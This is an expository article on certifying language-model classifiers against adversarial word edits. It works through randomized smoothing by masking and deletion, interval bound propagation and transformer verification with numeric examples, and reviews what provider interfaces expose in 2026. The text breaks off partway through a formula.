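# Robustness certificates for language models served as black boxes

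## What a robustness certificate promises and what a black-box service reveals

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's label for one input does not change under any alteration within a stated limit. Computer scientists developed such proofs in the late 2010s for image classifiers and small text classifiers, because small deliberate changes to an input could make neural networks give wrong answers. Most of the early proofs start from the network's weights, the internal numbers set by training, and this restricts them to small networks. Linyi Li rates one main family of these methods as suitable for models under a million parameters in a 2025 talk, *Certified Trustworthiness in the era of Large Language Models*, whereas large language models have billions. The companies that sell the leading models also keep the weights secret, so customers have only black-box access, meaning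 they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see weights or internal values. Randomized smoothing is one method of proof that can work with only black-box access.

### A sorting task and its vocabulary

A firm might rent a language model to sort the few thousand customer messages it receives each day into "urgent" and "routine". This is an ordinary use, and Anthropic, for instance, recommends its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 for classification and routing. Suppose a customer writes a hundred words about a heater that smells of gas, and the model labels the message urgent. Changing "smells" to "reeks" could change the label to routine, though no human reader would treat the two versions differently.

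Nobody meant any harm in that case, but someone who wants a sales pitch to reach a human agent can deliberately search for such words. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model mislabels it. Many proposed defenses worked against the attacks known at the time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attackers later broke most of them, and that the failure of one attack doesn't show that others will fail. A certificate is meant to guarantee that no attack can succeed using only the alterations it covers.

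Those alterations make up the threat model, the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. For the sorting firm, suppose the attacker can replace up to d words with any other words. This is generous to the attacker, since the new words can be nonsense or reverse the meaning, but it leaves out inserting and deleting words. Li proposes a broader requirement for language models, that the "attitude" of the model's response must stay the same when an attacker adds, removes or modifies up to a fixed percentage of tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads). Somebody has to decide what counts as the same attitude in open-ended answers, a problem that sorting avoids because its answer is a label.

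The certified radius is the largest number of alterations for which the certificate holds on a given input. Each input has its own radius, so one message may have a radius of five words and the next a radius of zero. To describe a whole system, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0, where the radius measures the overall size of the change to the pixels. Those two classifiers correctly labeled 67% and 44% of unaltered photographs, respectively.

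Sometimes a method abstains, meaning it returns no certificate, or no label at all. An exact method abstains only when an alteration that flips the label exists, but Cohen and colleagues report that no exact method had scaled past networks of moderate size. Certification of larger networks relies on conservative methods, which are sound (they certify only safe inputs) but incomplete (they decline to certify some safe inputs).

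### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing replaces the single query with a vote. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, sends each one to the original model, and returns the majority label. The original model, here the rented one, is called the base model, and the whole system is called the smoothed classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues, and Bai Li and colleagues, had already proved guarantees for this construction when Cohen and colleagues gave it its present name and derived the largest radius that can be certified from the votes alone. They added Gaussian noise to the pixels of images. A firm with black-box access cannot sensibly add a little noise to a word, so methods for text hide words instead.

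For the sorting firm the recipe runs as follows.

1. Make copies of the message. In each copy, replace every word with a blank marker with probability b, independently of the other words.
2. Send a small batch of copies to the model and note the most frequent label. This is the candidate.
3. Send a larger, fresh batch of n copies and count the votes for the candidate.
4. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true share, meaning the share it would get over all possible ways of masking the message.
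5. Subtract the largest share that an attacker could take away by changing d words. If more than one half remains, the label is certified for d words. If not, abstain.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies for the second step and 100,000 for the third. The two batches have to be separate because if a label won the first batch by luck, reusing those copies would inflate the estimate.

The fourth step uses a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose k of n copies voted for the candidate, and let α be the risk of error that the firm accepts. The lower bound is the true share p at which k or more votes out of n would have probability α. If the true share were any smaller, a count this high would have a probability below α. When all n copies agree, the condition reduces to p^n = α, so the bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 (99.9% confidence), 135 unanimous copies give a lower bound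 of 0.95.

The confidence level applies to each message separately, so a firm that certifies 5,000 messages a day at 99.9% confidence could get up to five invalid bounds a day on average.

### How many votes an attacker can take

The fifth step contains the proof. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, developed it for images with hidden pixels, and the same argument applies to words.

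Let x be the original message and x′ a version in which the attacker has replaced d words. Apply the same random mask to both. With probability b^d the mask covers all d of the changed positions. The two copies are then identical, and the model, which sees only the copy, has the same chance of giving each label. With probability 1 - b^d at least one changed word stays visible. Nothing is known about the model's behaviour on those copies, so the proof assumes the worst, namely that every one of them voted for the candidate before the attack and none does afterwards. The candidate's share can therefore fall by at most

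1 - b^d.

No property of the model enters the argument. Its size and training are irrelevant, and so is the attacker's cleverness in choosing words.

Levine and Feizi keep a fixed number of positions visible instead of masking each one independently. If k of n positions stay visible, an attacker who changes d positions can lower a label's probability by at most 1 - C(n - d, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. For a hundred-word message with ten words visible and five changed, this bound is 0.416. Masking each word independently with probability b = 0.9 gives 0.410.

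Suppose the firm masks with b = 0.9 and the lower bound for "urgent" is 0.95. With two labels, "urgent" wins as long as its share stays above one half.

| Words changed | Largest possible loss | Share that must remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.540 |
| 6 | 0.469 | 0.481 |

Five changed words leave about 0.54 and six leave 0.48, so the certified radius is five. (With more than two labels a remaining share above one half is still enough, since no other label can then have more.)

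More queries would help only a little. A radius of six needs a lower bound just under 0.97, which the firm can reach with 217 copies if the vote is unanimous. A radius of seven is impossible at this masking rate with any number of copies, because seven changed words could take away 0.52 of the votes, and even a candidate that started with all of them could lose its majority.

The firm could mask more heavily, but the model would then have less text to classify, which is the method's main trade-off. At b = 0.9, the model has to recognise a gas leak from about ten words of a hundred-word message. The problem is much worse for short messages. About one in eight masked copies of a twenty-word message is completely blank, and the model gives all the blank copies the same label. If that label is "routine", then "urgent" can get at most 88% of the votes, which is too little for a radius of five.

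Levine and Feizi found the same tension in 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their smoothed classifier was right about 97% of the time with 45 pixels visible and about 32% of the time with five. For text, *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for an earlier masking defence, RanMASK, on AG News, a standard collection of news stories sorted by topic. Raising the masking rate from 0.4 to 0.9 lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1% and raised the median radius from one word to five.

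The last figure agrees with the worked example but should not count as confirmation, because the published radii were calculated differently. At a masking rate of 0.5 or below, a single changed word can change at least half the votes, so the bound derived above certifies nothing, yet RanMASK has a median radius of one word at 0.4 and at 0.5. The published calculation includes a further factor, β, which *MaskPure* approximates, following the RanMASK work, so the resulting radii are estimates and have less force than a proof.

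Masking is still in use. *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to search engines, where an attacker edits a document to raise its ranking. The paper gives the same reason why masking works, which is that the changed words will rarely all be visible together if the attacker changed few words and the defender hides many.

### Why a safe message can fail

The derivation also shows why a certified radius can be smaller than the true one. A model that answers "routine" to every text has an unlimited true radius, because no attacker can change its answer. The masking certificate at b = 0.9 still stops at six words, because the same votes could come from a model whose answer flips whenever its input includes a changed word. Telling the two models apart from outside would require trying the altered texts, and there are far too many to try.

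Real models lie in between. Most copies in which a changed word is visible probably keep their label, but the proof assumes that none of them do. In Levine and Feizi's tests on handwritten digits, the certificates covered a median of 8 changed pixels, while their attacks on the same kind of classifier needed a median of 31 to succeed. The true limit for a typical image is somewhere from 8 to 31, since a better attack might have succeeded with fewer.

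The finite number of votes also makes the certificate more conservative, because the lower bound is nearly always below the true share. A message whose true share is 0.92 would have a radius of five if the firm knew that share exactly, but may get only three or four from a modest sample. The firm can narrow this gap with more queries.

An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that an altered input can push the vote close to a tie, so that the smoothed classifier returns no label even though the certified label would still win a complete count. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, one of their classifiers abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The firm should decide beforehand where to send messages that get no label. If they go to a human agent, the author of the sales pitch achieves the goal without changing any label.

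### Which classifier, and which message

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. If the firm computes a certificate but then sends each message to the rented model once, unmasked, the certificate doesn't cover the system the firm is using. For the certificate to apply, the label has to come from a vote over masked copies of the message. The proof concerns the vote over all possible masks, but the firm samples only some of them, so Levine and Feizi give the sampled label a small error probability, separate from the certificate's.

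The firm sees only the message that arrives, not the original that an attacker may have changed. It can certify the received message without knowing whether anyone has tampered with it. If that message has a certified radius of five, every text within five replaced words of it gets the same label. Because distance is the same in both directions, those texts include the original if the attacker replaced no more than five words.

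### What the interfaces expose in late 2026

Smoothing needs only labels, though other methods can use more of the model's output than that. Some of the proof's conditions also depend on how the provider runs the service, so it matters what the main providers let a customer see and set.

Token probabilities would be the most useful extra. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a customer who could read the probabilities of "urgent" and "routine" would learn from one reply what otherwise takes many votes. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its interfaces, describes an option to return them for the tokens in the answer and for up to 20 alternatives at each position, but cautions that support differs by model. For the newest models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the option unless they have set reasoning effort, which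 controls how much the model reasons before it answers, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so a firm that wants probabilities could try those three with reasoning switched off.

Anthropic seems never to have offered token probabilities. *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library, lists the parameters of a request, and none of them is for token probabilities. The reference for Google's cloud service does have fields for them, but a developer on the company's forum reports in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer interface leaves them out.

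Providers have also restricted sampling settings. The best known is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, a model nearly always picks the most likely token and so tends to repeat its answers. OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 covers temperature as well as probabilities, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value. According to Anthropic, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 with a non-default temperature returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the same can happen with Claude Haiku 5.5, the model the sorting firm would probably choose. Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese guide to controlling responses, lists temperature as unsupported for the company's latest general-use Gemini models, though the sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ* still sets it. OpenAI's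 interface also has a "seed" setting for repeatable answers, but the company has deprecated it and never guaranteed that answers would repeat.

A firm can thus no longer count on a leading model to give the same answer each time it gets the same input, but a certificate can still hold without this. Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for any base model, "deterministic or random". The masking argument also covers random models, since two identical copies have the same probability of each label even when the answers vary. However, the Clopper-Pearson bound requires the votes to be independent draws with the same probabilities throughout, so the model must not change while the firm collects them.

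The providers offer more on fixed versions. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and to release any new version under a new name. OpenAI provides snapshots for the same purpose, and its *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one, which has the same name as the model. Some names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI switched "chat-latest" to a newer model in August, October and November 2026, so a certificate computed under that name in September would have been of little use to a customer by December.

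Anthropic says that even when a model's weights are fixed, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it can change, sometimes with small differences in behaviour. In September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled image inputs without changing the models' names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

OpenAI's Decisions API, released in October, suits the sorting firm rather well because it uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text into typed answers. Votes are easier to count when every reply is one of the permitted labels. Any other reply, such as a refusal, has to count as a vote against the candidate label.

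### Stability, correctness and identity

When the firm's system reports "urgent, certified for five words", a manager may take it to mean three things. The certificate guarantees the first, that replacing any five or fewer words will not change the label, at the stated confidence level.

The second is that the answer is correct, and a certificate contains no evidence about that. If the model misreads the message about the heater and labels most of the masked copies "routine", the system will certify "routine" just as it would certify the right label. Certified accuracy combines the two, but only as an overall figure for a set of test messages that a person has already labeled correctly. Nobody has the right label for this morning's message yet. The two promises can even conflict. Five well-chosen replacements can turn a report of a gas leak into a note of thanks for a prompt repair. Both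 texts are within the radius, so both get the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

The third promise is that the answer comes from the model the provider named. The proof does not establish this. It assumes that the n votes came from one classifier and applies to that classifier, whichever it was. If the provider had sent the requests to a cheaper model, the vote count and the arithmetic would look the same, and the certificate would be valid for the cheaper model. If the service changed overnight, a certificate from Monday's votes would not cover Tuesday's messages. The model name in the documentation is only the provider's claim, so a customer who wants stronger evidence has to test the service.

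## Proving robustness from the inside: interval bounds on small text classifiers

Anyone with a network's weights can prove robustness without collecting votes, by calculating how far each label's score can move when the words change. Two groups brought this approach to text in 2019. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained small classifiers whose labels provably stay the same under any combination of listed synonym swaps.

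The masking certificate allows only a few replacements, whereas their attacker can replace every word at once, but only with words from a list. Each word has up to eight permitted replacements, chosen by closeness in a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) adjusted to keep antonyms apart. A language model then removes replacements that look implausible in context. The permitted swaps preserve meaning only roughly, since they include "worst" to "toughest" and "bad" to "wicked".

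The median film review in their data has 10^31 permitted variants, too many to check one by one. Treating all synonyms as the same word would simplify the problem, but synonyms of synonyms can have very different meanings. Jia and colleagues found that chaining them would merge 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### From synonyms to a box

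The network receives each word as a vector. For each coordinate, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and largest values across the vectors for the word and its permitted replacements. These ranges form a box that contains every permitted vector and many points that don't correspond to any word. A hundred-word message gives a hundred boxes, which together cover all its variants.

Interval bound propagation pushes the boxes through the network one layer at a time. Most layers compute weighted sums. The largest possible sum uses the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight, and the smallest sum uses the opposite ends. If input j has midpoint m_j, half-width r_j and weight w_j, and the layer adds a constant c, the sum lies within

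Σ w_j m_j + c ± Σ |w_j| r_j.

Many layers then apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. The last layer produces a range for the score. With two labels, the sign of the score decides the label, so a range entirely on one side of zero is a certificate.

Suppose a message is the single word "smells", the permitted replacements are "reeks" and "stinks", and a positive score means the message is urgent. The word vectors in this example have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, whereas the real ones started with 300.

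| Quantity | smells | reeks | stinks | Range from the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| h₁ = 2x₁ - x₂ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| h₂ = x₁ + x₂ - 4 | -1 | 1 | 2 | -1 to 2 |
| h₂ after ReLU | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Score = h₁ - h₂ + 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 6.5 |

For h₁, the midpoint is 2 × 2.5 - 2 = 3 and the half-width is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, so h₁ lies between 1 and 5. ReLU leaves h₁ unchanged because this range is positive, and the score uses h₂ after ReLU. The score can't fall below 0.5, so the label is urgent for all three words.

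The lower bound is two points below the lowest real score, 2.5. One point of the gap arises because the box includes (2, 3), which scores 1.5 but corresponds to no word. The other arises because the calculation bounds h₁ and h₂ separately. It combines the lowest h₁, which occurs at (2, 3), with the highest h₂, which occurs at (3, 3), although no single vector produces both. If the constant in the last row were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the lower bound would be -0.5 and the method would abstain, even though all three words would still score at least 1.5.

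### Training a network to pass

Networks trained normally almost never pass this test. Jia and colleagues therefore trained theirs on a weighted mix of the usual error and the worst error the intervals allow, starting with tiny boxes and gradually enlarging them. They also let the network adjust its word vectors before the boxes were drawn, so that synonyms could move closer together and fit in smaller boxes. Without that step, no convolutional network got above 52.2% certified accuracy in development.

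The main test ran three kinds of network on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labeled positive or negative. A bag-of-words model averages the word vectors, a convolutional network looks at short runs of neighboring words, and an LSTM reads the words in order while updating a memory. The attack columns give accuracy against a genetic algorithm that searches for combinations of word swaps that make the model misclassify a review.

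| Network | Ordinary training: under attack | Ordinary training: certified | Certified training: under attack | Certified training: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 9.6% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true share of reviews that a model classifies correctly under every permitted swap lies between the interval-bound figure and the search figure. The first can be too low because the intervals can be too wide, and the second can be too high because the search can miss a successful attack. For the certified convolutional network, the two figures differ by less than one percentage point. For the ordinary one, the true share is at most 7.9%, so most of its failures are real and not caused by loose bounds.

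Certified training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. Computing a thousand certificates, however, took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, certified training raised a small attention-based model's certified accuracy from 1.4% to 72.4%.

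Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, worked in parallel on attackers who can make only a few changes. Using a box for every word would give looser bounds than necessary, because the boxes allow all the words to change at once. Huang and colleagues instead take the smallest convex shape containing every text with exactly one change, and stretch it in proportion to the number of changes allowed.

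Their texts were short enough for some exhaustive checks, which help show what attacks can miss. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, they trained a character-level network against HotFlip, a known attack. The network classified 74.9% of sentences correctly when HotFlip chose up to three typos. Its accuracy fell to 25.8% when they tried every permitted set of typos, more than 1.4 million for some sentences. A network trained with interval bounds was 73.1% accurate under the same exhaustive check.

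### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Huang and colleagues used shallow networks and warned that the bounds would probably be looser in deeper ones. Jia and colleagues suggested that looser bounds also explain their LSTM's weaker results, since its chain of calculations grows with the length of the text.

A rough calculation shows how fast this can happen. If each layer has 100 neurons, with weights of equal size and random signs, and we ignore ReLU, then each input reaches each output two layers later along 100 paths. The positive and negative paths mostly cancel, leaving a net effect about the size of ten paths. Interval arithmetic drops the signs and adds up all 100, so it overstates the effect roughly tenfold. Each further layer multiplies the overstatement by about ten, or by about a hundred if the layers have 10,000 neurons.

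Certified training finds weights that keep this excess small, but this constraint limits what the network can learn. Jia and colleagues' certified convolutional network reached only 86% accuracy on its training reviews, less than the ordinary network achieved on held-out reviews. Making it deeper or wider did not solve the problem.

### Attention multiplies two unknowns

Large language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. At each position in the text, a transformer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at one position by the keys at all positions, converts the products into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights.

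In the layers described so far, a fixed weight multiplies an uncertain input. In attention the query and the key both depend on the words, so both factors are uncertain, and so are the shares and the values in the averaging step. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, published the first verification method for such networks. They replace each product with simpler linear bounds. If x is at least a and y is at least b, then (x - a)(y - b) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

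xy ≥ bx + ay - ab.

The gap between the product and this lower bound is (x - a)(y - b). If x and y each have a range of width 2, the gap can reach 4, and if both widths double, it can reach 16. Each attention step therefore magnifies the looseness from earlier layers. Linear bounds preserve some of the cancellations that plain intervals lose, because they record how each quantity depends on the input. Shi and colleagues report much tighter results with them than with interval bound propagation.

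Attention also makes every position depend on every other, and tracking these dependencies takes time and memory. Shi and colleagues reduce this overhead by a factor that grows with the length of the text.

Their certificate covers a ball around the vector of each word that may change, so it protects against a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside that ball. In the example above, "reeks" is 1.41 away from "smells" and "stinks" is 2.24 away, so a ball of radius 2 would cover only "reeks".

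Progress since then has been slow. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still treat the 2020 method as the state of the art and describe transformer verification as at "a very early stage". They point out that a product has two valid bounding planes on each side, and that Shi and colleagues always use the same one, though either can be tighter. Using both would make the number of bounds grow exponentially from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues instead express the better of the two with a ReLU, for which good linear bounds already exist. They tested ten models on 1,400 sentiment tasks and got tighter results on most of them, though their method was somewhat slower. One of the models was TinyBERT, a compressed version of the early transformer BERT with at most tens of millions of parameters.

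Exact answers are even harder to compute. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) computed the exact limit for transformers that use a simpler function to produce the attention shares, but they applied it to lane departure warnings for cars rather than to text.

### Bounding slopes instead of ranges

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) instead uses a growth bound matrix M, whose entry M_ij is an upper limit on how steeply output i can change with input j. If each input j moves by δ_j, output i can move by at most Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|.

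In the worked example, the slope of the score never exceeds 2 in either coordinate. Going from "smells" to "stinks" moves the coordinates by 1 and 2, so under the growth bound the score could fall by as much as 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6, from 4.5 to -1.5. The bound is valid but too loose to certify this swap, which the intervals did certify.

Bouri and Saoud add the entries of M to the training error, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes. They derive the matrix for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a sequence model that updates a running state by linear rules. Training is much faster than with intervals. One pass over IMDB with an LSTM that reads in both directions took 25 seconds instead of nearly five minutes. Their experiments use BERT only as a frozen source of word vectors for a small network. The matrix does not cover BERT's own layers, where changing one word can alter the vectors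 of all the others.

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB matches the accuracy in its results table on a sample of test reviews under a single attack, a search method called particle swarm optimisation. The paper does not report how many reviews have labels guaranteed by the inequality. The gap that Huang and colleagues found between 74.9% and 25.8% is a good reason not to treat accuracy under attack as a certificate. For LSTMs, the training penalty also uses only the last step in each reading direction, and a bound on that step alone does not limit how much an earlier word can change the memory that reaches it.

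*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) applies the successor method to LSTMs and convolutional networks. This method also limits curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes change, which adds a second term to the bound, ½ Σ T_ijk |δ_j||δ_k|, where T contains limits on the second derivatives. The term has no effect on convolutional networks with ReLU, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so *S-GBT* uses a smooth activation function instead.

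They single out a result of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a ten-topic classification task, against 67.3% for the 2025 method. This is again accuracy under attack, and it counts only texts that the model classified correctly beforehand. The model was right on 63.3% of unaltered texts, so it would still classify about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The 2025 paper mentions no such restriction on its sample. If its figures cover all sampled texts, the new method did worse than the old one in all twelve comparisons.

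### Scale and access

The networks in the growth bound experiments are tiny by current standards. The published settings imply that the convolutional network has about 460,000 weights and the LSTM about 190,000, excluding word vectors. A language model with ten billion parameters, a modest size today, has more than 20,000 times as many as the convolutional network.

A language model that reasons before answering is harder still to certify, because it generates text one token at a time and each token becomes part of its input. When the bounds leave two possible next tokens, the proof has to cover both continuations, and the number of branches can grow with every token. Jia and colleagues left open whether intervals could give useful bounds even for machine translation.

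The second barrier is access, since every calculation in this section needs the model's weights. A provider could remove this barrier by publishing the weights, or by running the calculation itself and sending the customer the result, which the customer would then have to trust. The two barriers are separate. Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute intervals for it, but having the weights does not make the intervals tighter.

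A provider, unlike a customer, could also train the model for certification from the start. The film-review results suggest that this matters as much as access, because certified accuracy for the same kind of network rose from 0.1% to 74.2% when only the training changed. But the provider would have to fix the list of permitted swaps in advance and accept some loss of accuracy for every customer, including those who never asked for a certificate. Nobody has shown that such training works for a model with billions of parameters, so scale would remain a barrier even with the provider's full cooperation.

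Randomized smoothing avoids both barriers because its proof uses only the model's answers. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used it to certify BERT against synonym swaps in the same year that Shi and colleagues published the first transformer verifier.

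## Deleting words at random: certificates against edited text

SAFER's guarantee depends on a fixed list of synonyms. Ye and colleagues give each word a larger set of up to 100 related words, then make copies of the text in which every word is replaced by a random member of its set. If the sets for "smells" and "reeks" overlap heavily, the copies look much the same whichever word the message contains, so swapping one for the other changes few votes. With BERT as the base model, SAFER reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB film reviews against an attacker who could swap every word at once. An existing attack had cut ordinary BERT's accuracy on that task from 91% to 20.1%.

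For a small convolutional network, increasing the size of the larger sets from 20 words to 100 raised certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16% while barely reducing ordinary accuracy. With 1,000 words per set, certified accuracy fell to 65.13%, because the copies differed too much from the original text for the network to classify them well.

SAFER's proof doesn't cover an attacker who picks a word from outside the list, or who adds or removes a single word.

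### Edits that the earlier certificates leave out

RanMASK, from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, does not need the list. It hides random words, as the sorting firm does, and its certificate allows an attacker to replace a word with any other word or with a misspelling.

One inserted word is enough to escape this certificate. Blank markers keep their places, so every masked copy of a hundred-word message has 100 slots, and every copy of a 101-word message has 101. No copy of one text can match a copy of the other, and the masking proof works by matching copies. Insertions are a real threat, too. BAE-I, an attack that inserts words suggested by a language model, cut an undefended classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 94.8% to 28.1% in tests by Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*. (This is a different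 Huang from the one who certified typos with interval bounds.)

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) cover synonym swaps, reordering, insertion and deletion. A classifier turns a text into a table of word vectors with one row per position, and they describe each operation as a rearrangement of the rows combined with a change to the vectors. They use a different kind of random noise for each operation and report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. For insertions, however, they add the noise to the word vectors, which a customer with black-box access cannot change.

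The certificates are also hard to translate into a number of edits. Deleting the first word of a hundred-word text moves its row 99 places to the end as padding and shifts the other 99 rows up by one, for a total of 198 places. According to Huang and colleagues, Text-CRS can certify at most 100 places of movement for such a text. It can therefore cover some deletions in the second half of the text, where fewer rows move, but it can't certify the text against a single deletion anywhere the attacker chooses.

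### Why deleting words also covers inserting them

Random deletion began as a defence for malware detectors. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) deleted random bytes from program files, classified each file by a vote over a detector's outputs on the shortened copies, and certified 91% of files at an edit distance of 128 bytes. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. The vote took a few thousand queries, whereas checking every file within that distance would have taken more than 10^308.

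A method that only deletes can also protect against insertions, because the proof requires only that two nearby texts often produce the same copies after random deletions. Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the random changes must be of the same kind as the attacker's.

Suppose the hundred-word heater message contains "the heater smells of gas", and an edited version has "the new heater reeks of gas" instead. The edit distance is two, one insertion and one substitution. The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest list of words that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here it has 99 words, which is all of the original except "smells", and all of the edited version except "new" and "reeks".

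If each word is deleted independently with probability 0.9, a copy of the original loses "smells" with probability 0.9, and a copy of the edited version loses both "new" and "reeks" with probability 0.81. After those deletions, either copy is a random shortened version of the same 99 words, and nothing in it indicates which text it came from.

Suppose the model labels 95% of the original's copies "urgent". Only 10% of the copies still contain "smells", so at least 85% of all copies are labeled "urgent" and lack that word. Copies without "smells" make up 90% of the total, so the model labels at least 0.85/0.9, or 94.4%, of them "urgent". The edited version produces copies of the same kind 81% of the time. "Urgent" therefore keeps at least 0.81 × 0.944 = 0.765 of the vote, even if every other copy gets a different label.

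In general, let p be the deletion rate and μ the label's share on the first text. If s words of the first text and t words of the second lie outside the common subsequence, the label's share on the second text is at least

p^(t - s) (μ - 1 + p^s).

Each insertion used to turn the first text into the second adds one to t, each deletion adds one to s, and each substitution adds one to both. If the attacker makes d substitutions and no other edits, the label loses at most 1 - p^d, which is the masking bound.

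### The radius formula

RS-Del handled two labels. CERT-ED extends the proof to any number of them and applies it to text, with words in place of bytes. Let μ₁ be a lower bound on the winning label's share and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The certified radius is

r = ⌊log_p((2 + μ₂ - μ₁)/2)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a winner at 0.95, a runner-up at 0.05 and a deletion rate of 0.9, the fraction is (2 + 0.05 - 0.95)/2 = 0.55. Since log₀.₉(0.55) = 5.67, the radius is five. Even a unanimous vote gives only log₀.₉(0.5) = 6.58, so no text can have a radius above six at this rate.

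Masking with the same votes also gave the firm a radius of five and a ceiling of six. The deletion certificate covers far more texts within that radius, since any of the five edits can be an insertion or a deletion as well as a substitution. Allowing these edits does not reduce the radius, because substitutions are always the attacker's most effective edits.

The certificate can cover more edits if the attacker only adds words. Suppose the author of the sales pitch added 21 words and made no other edits. The original is then the received message with those words removed, and a random copy of the received message loses all 21 with probability 0.9^21, or about 0.109. The other labels had at most 0.05 of the vote on the received message, so they can have at most 0.05/0.109 = 0.46 on the original. The firm can thus certify the label against 21 added words, compared with five edits of any kind.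 This larger radius applies only when the firm starts from a received message and certifies the label of its original. If the firm instead certified a clean message against words that someone might add later, the radius would be six.

Deleting words gives the model less information than masking them, because a shortened copy keeps the order of the remaining words but not their original positions or the length of the text. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. On AG News, whose stories average 38 words, masking did better at a rate of 0.9, with 92.4% accuracy and a median radius of four, against 91.7% and three for deletion. On film reviews, which average 231 words, deletion did better. At a rate of 0.95, it reached 85.6% accuracy, while masking fell to 50%, no better than guessing. They attribute masking's ​poor result to the model being confused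 by so many blank markers. Deletion also ran about three times as fast on average because its inputs were shorter.

In tests with actual attacks, CERT-ED beat RanMASK against every attack that swapped words or characters. But against the insertion attack BAE-I on film reviews, its accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 81.9% for RanMASK, even though CERT-ED's certificate covers insertions and RanMASK's does not. Part of the reason may be the ten-minute limit on each attack, which allows more attempts against a faster classifier. Most of these attacks presumably used more edits than either certificate covers.

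### A deletion rate that follows the length

At a deletion rate of 0.9, CERT-ED's median radius was six on both SpamAssassin, a collection of emails sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and LUN, a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles. Six is the largest radius possible at that rate, so the vote margins for at least half of these texts were wide enough to support a larger one. A higher rate would raise this limit but leave almost no words in short texts.

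Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate depend on the length. For a text of n words it is

ψ(n) = max(p_min, 1 - k/n),

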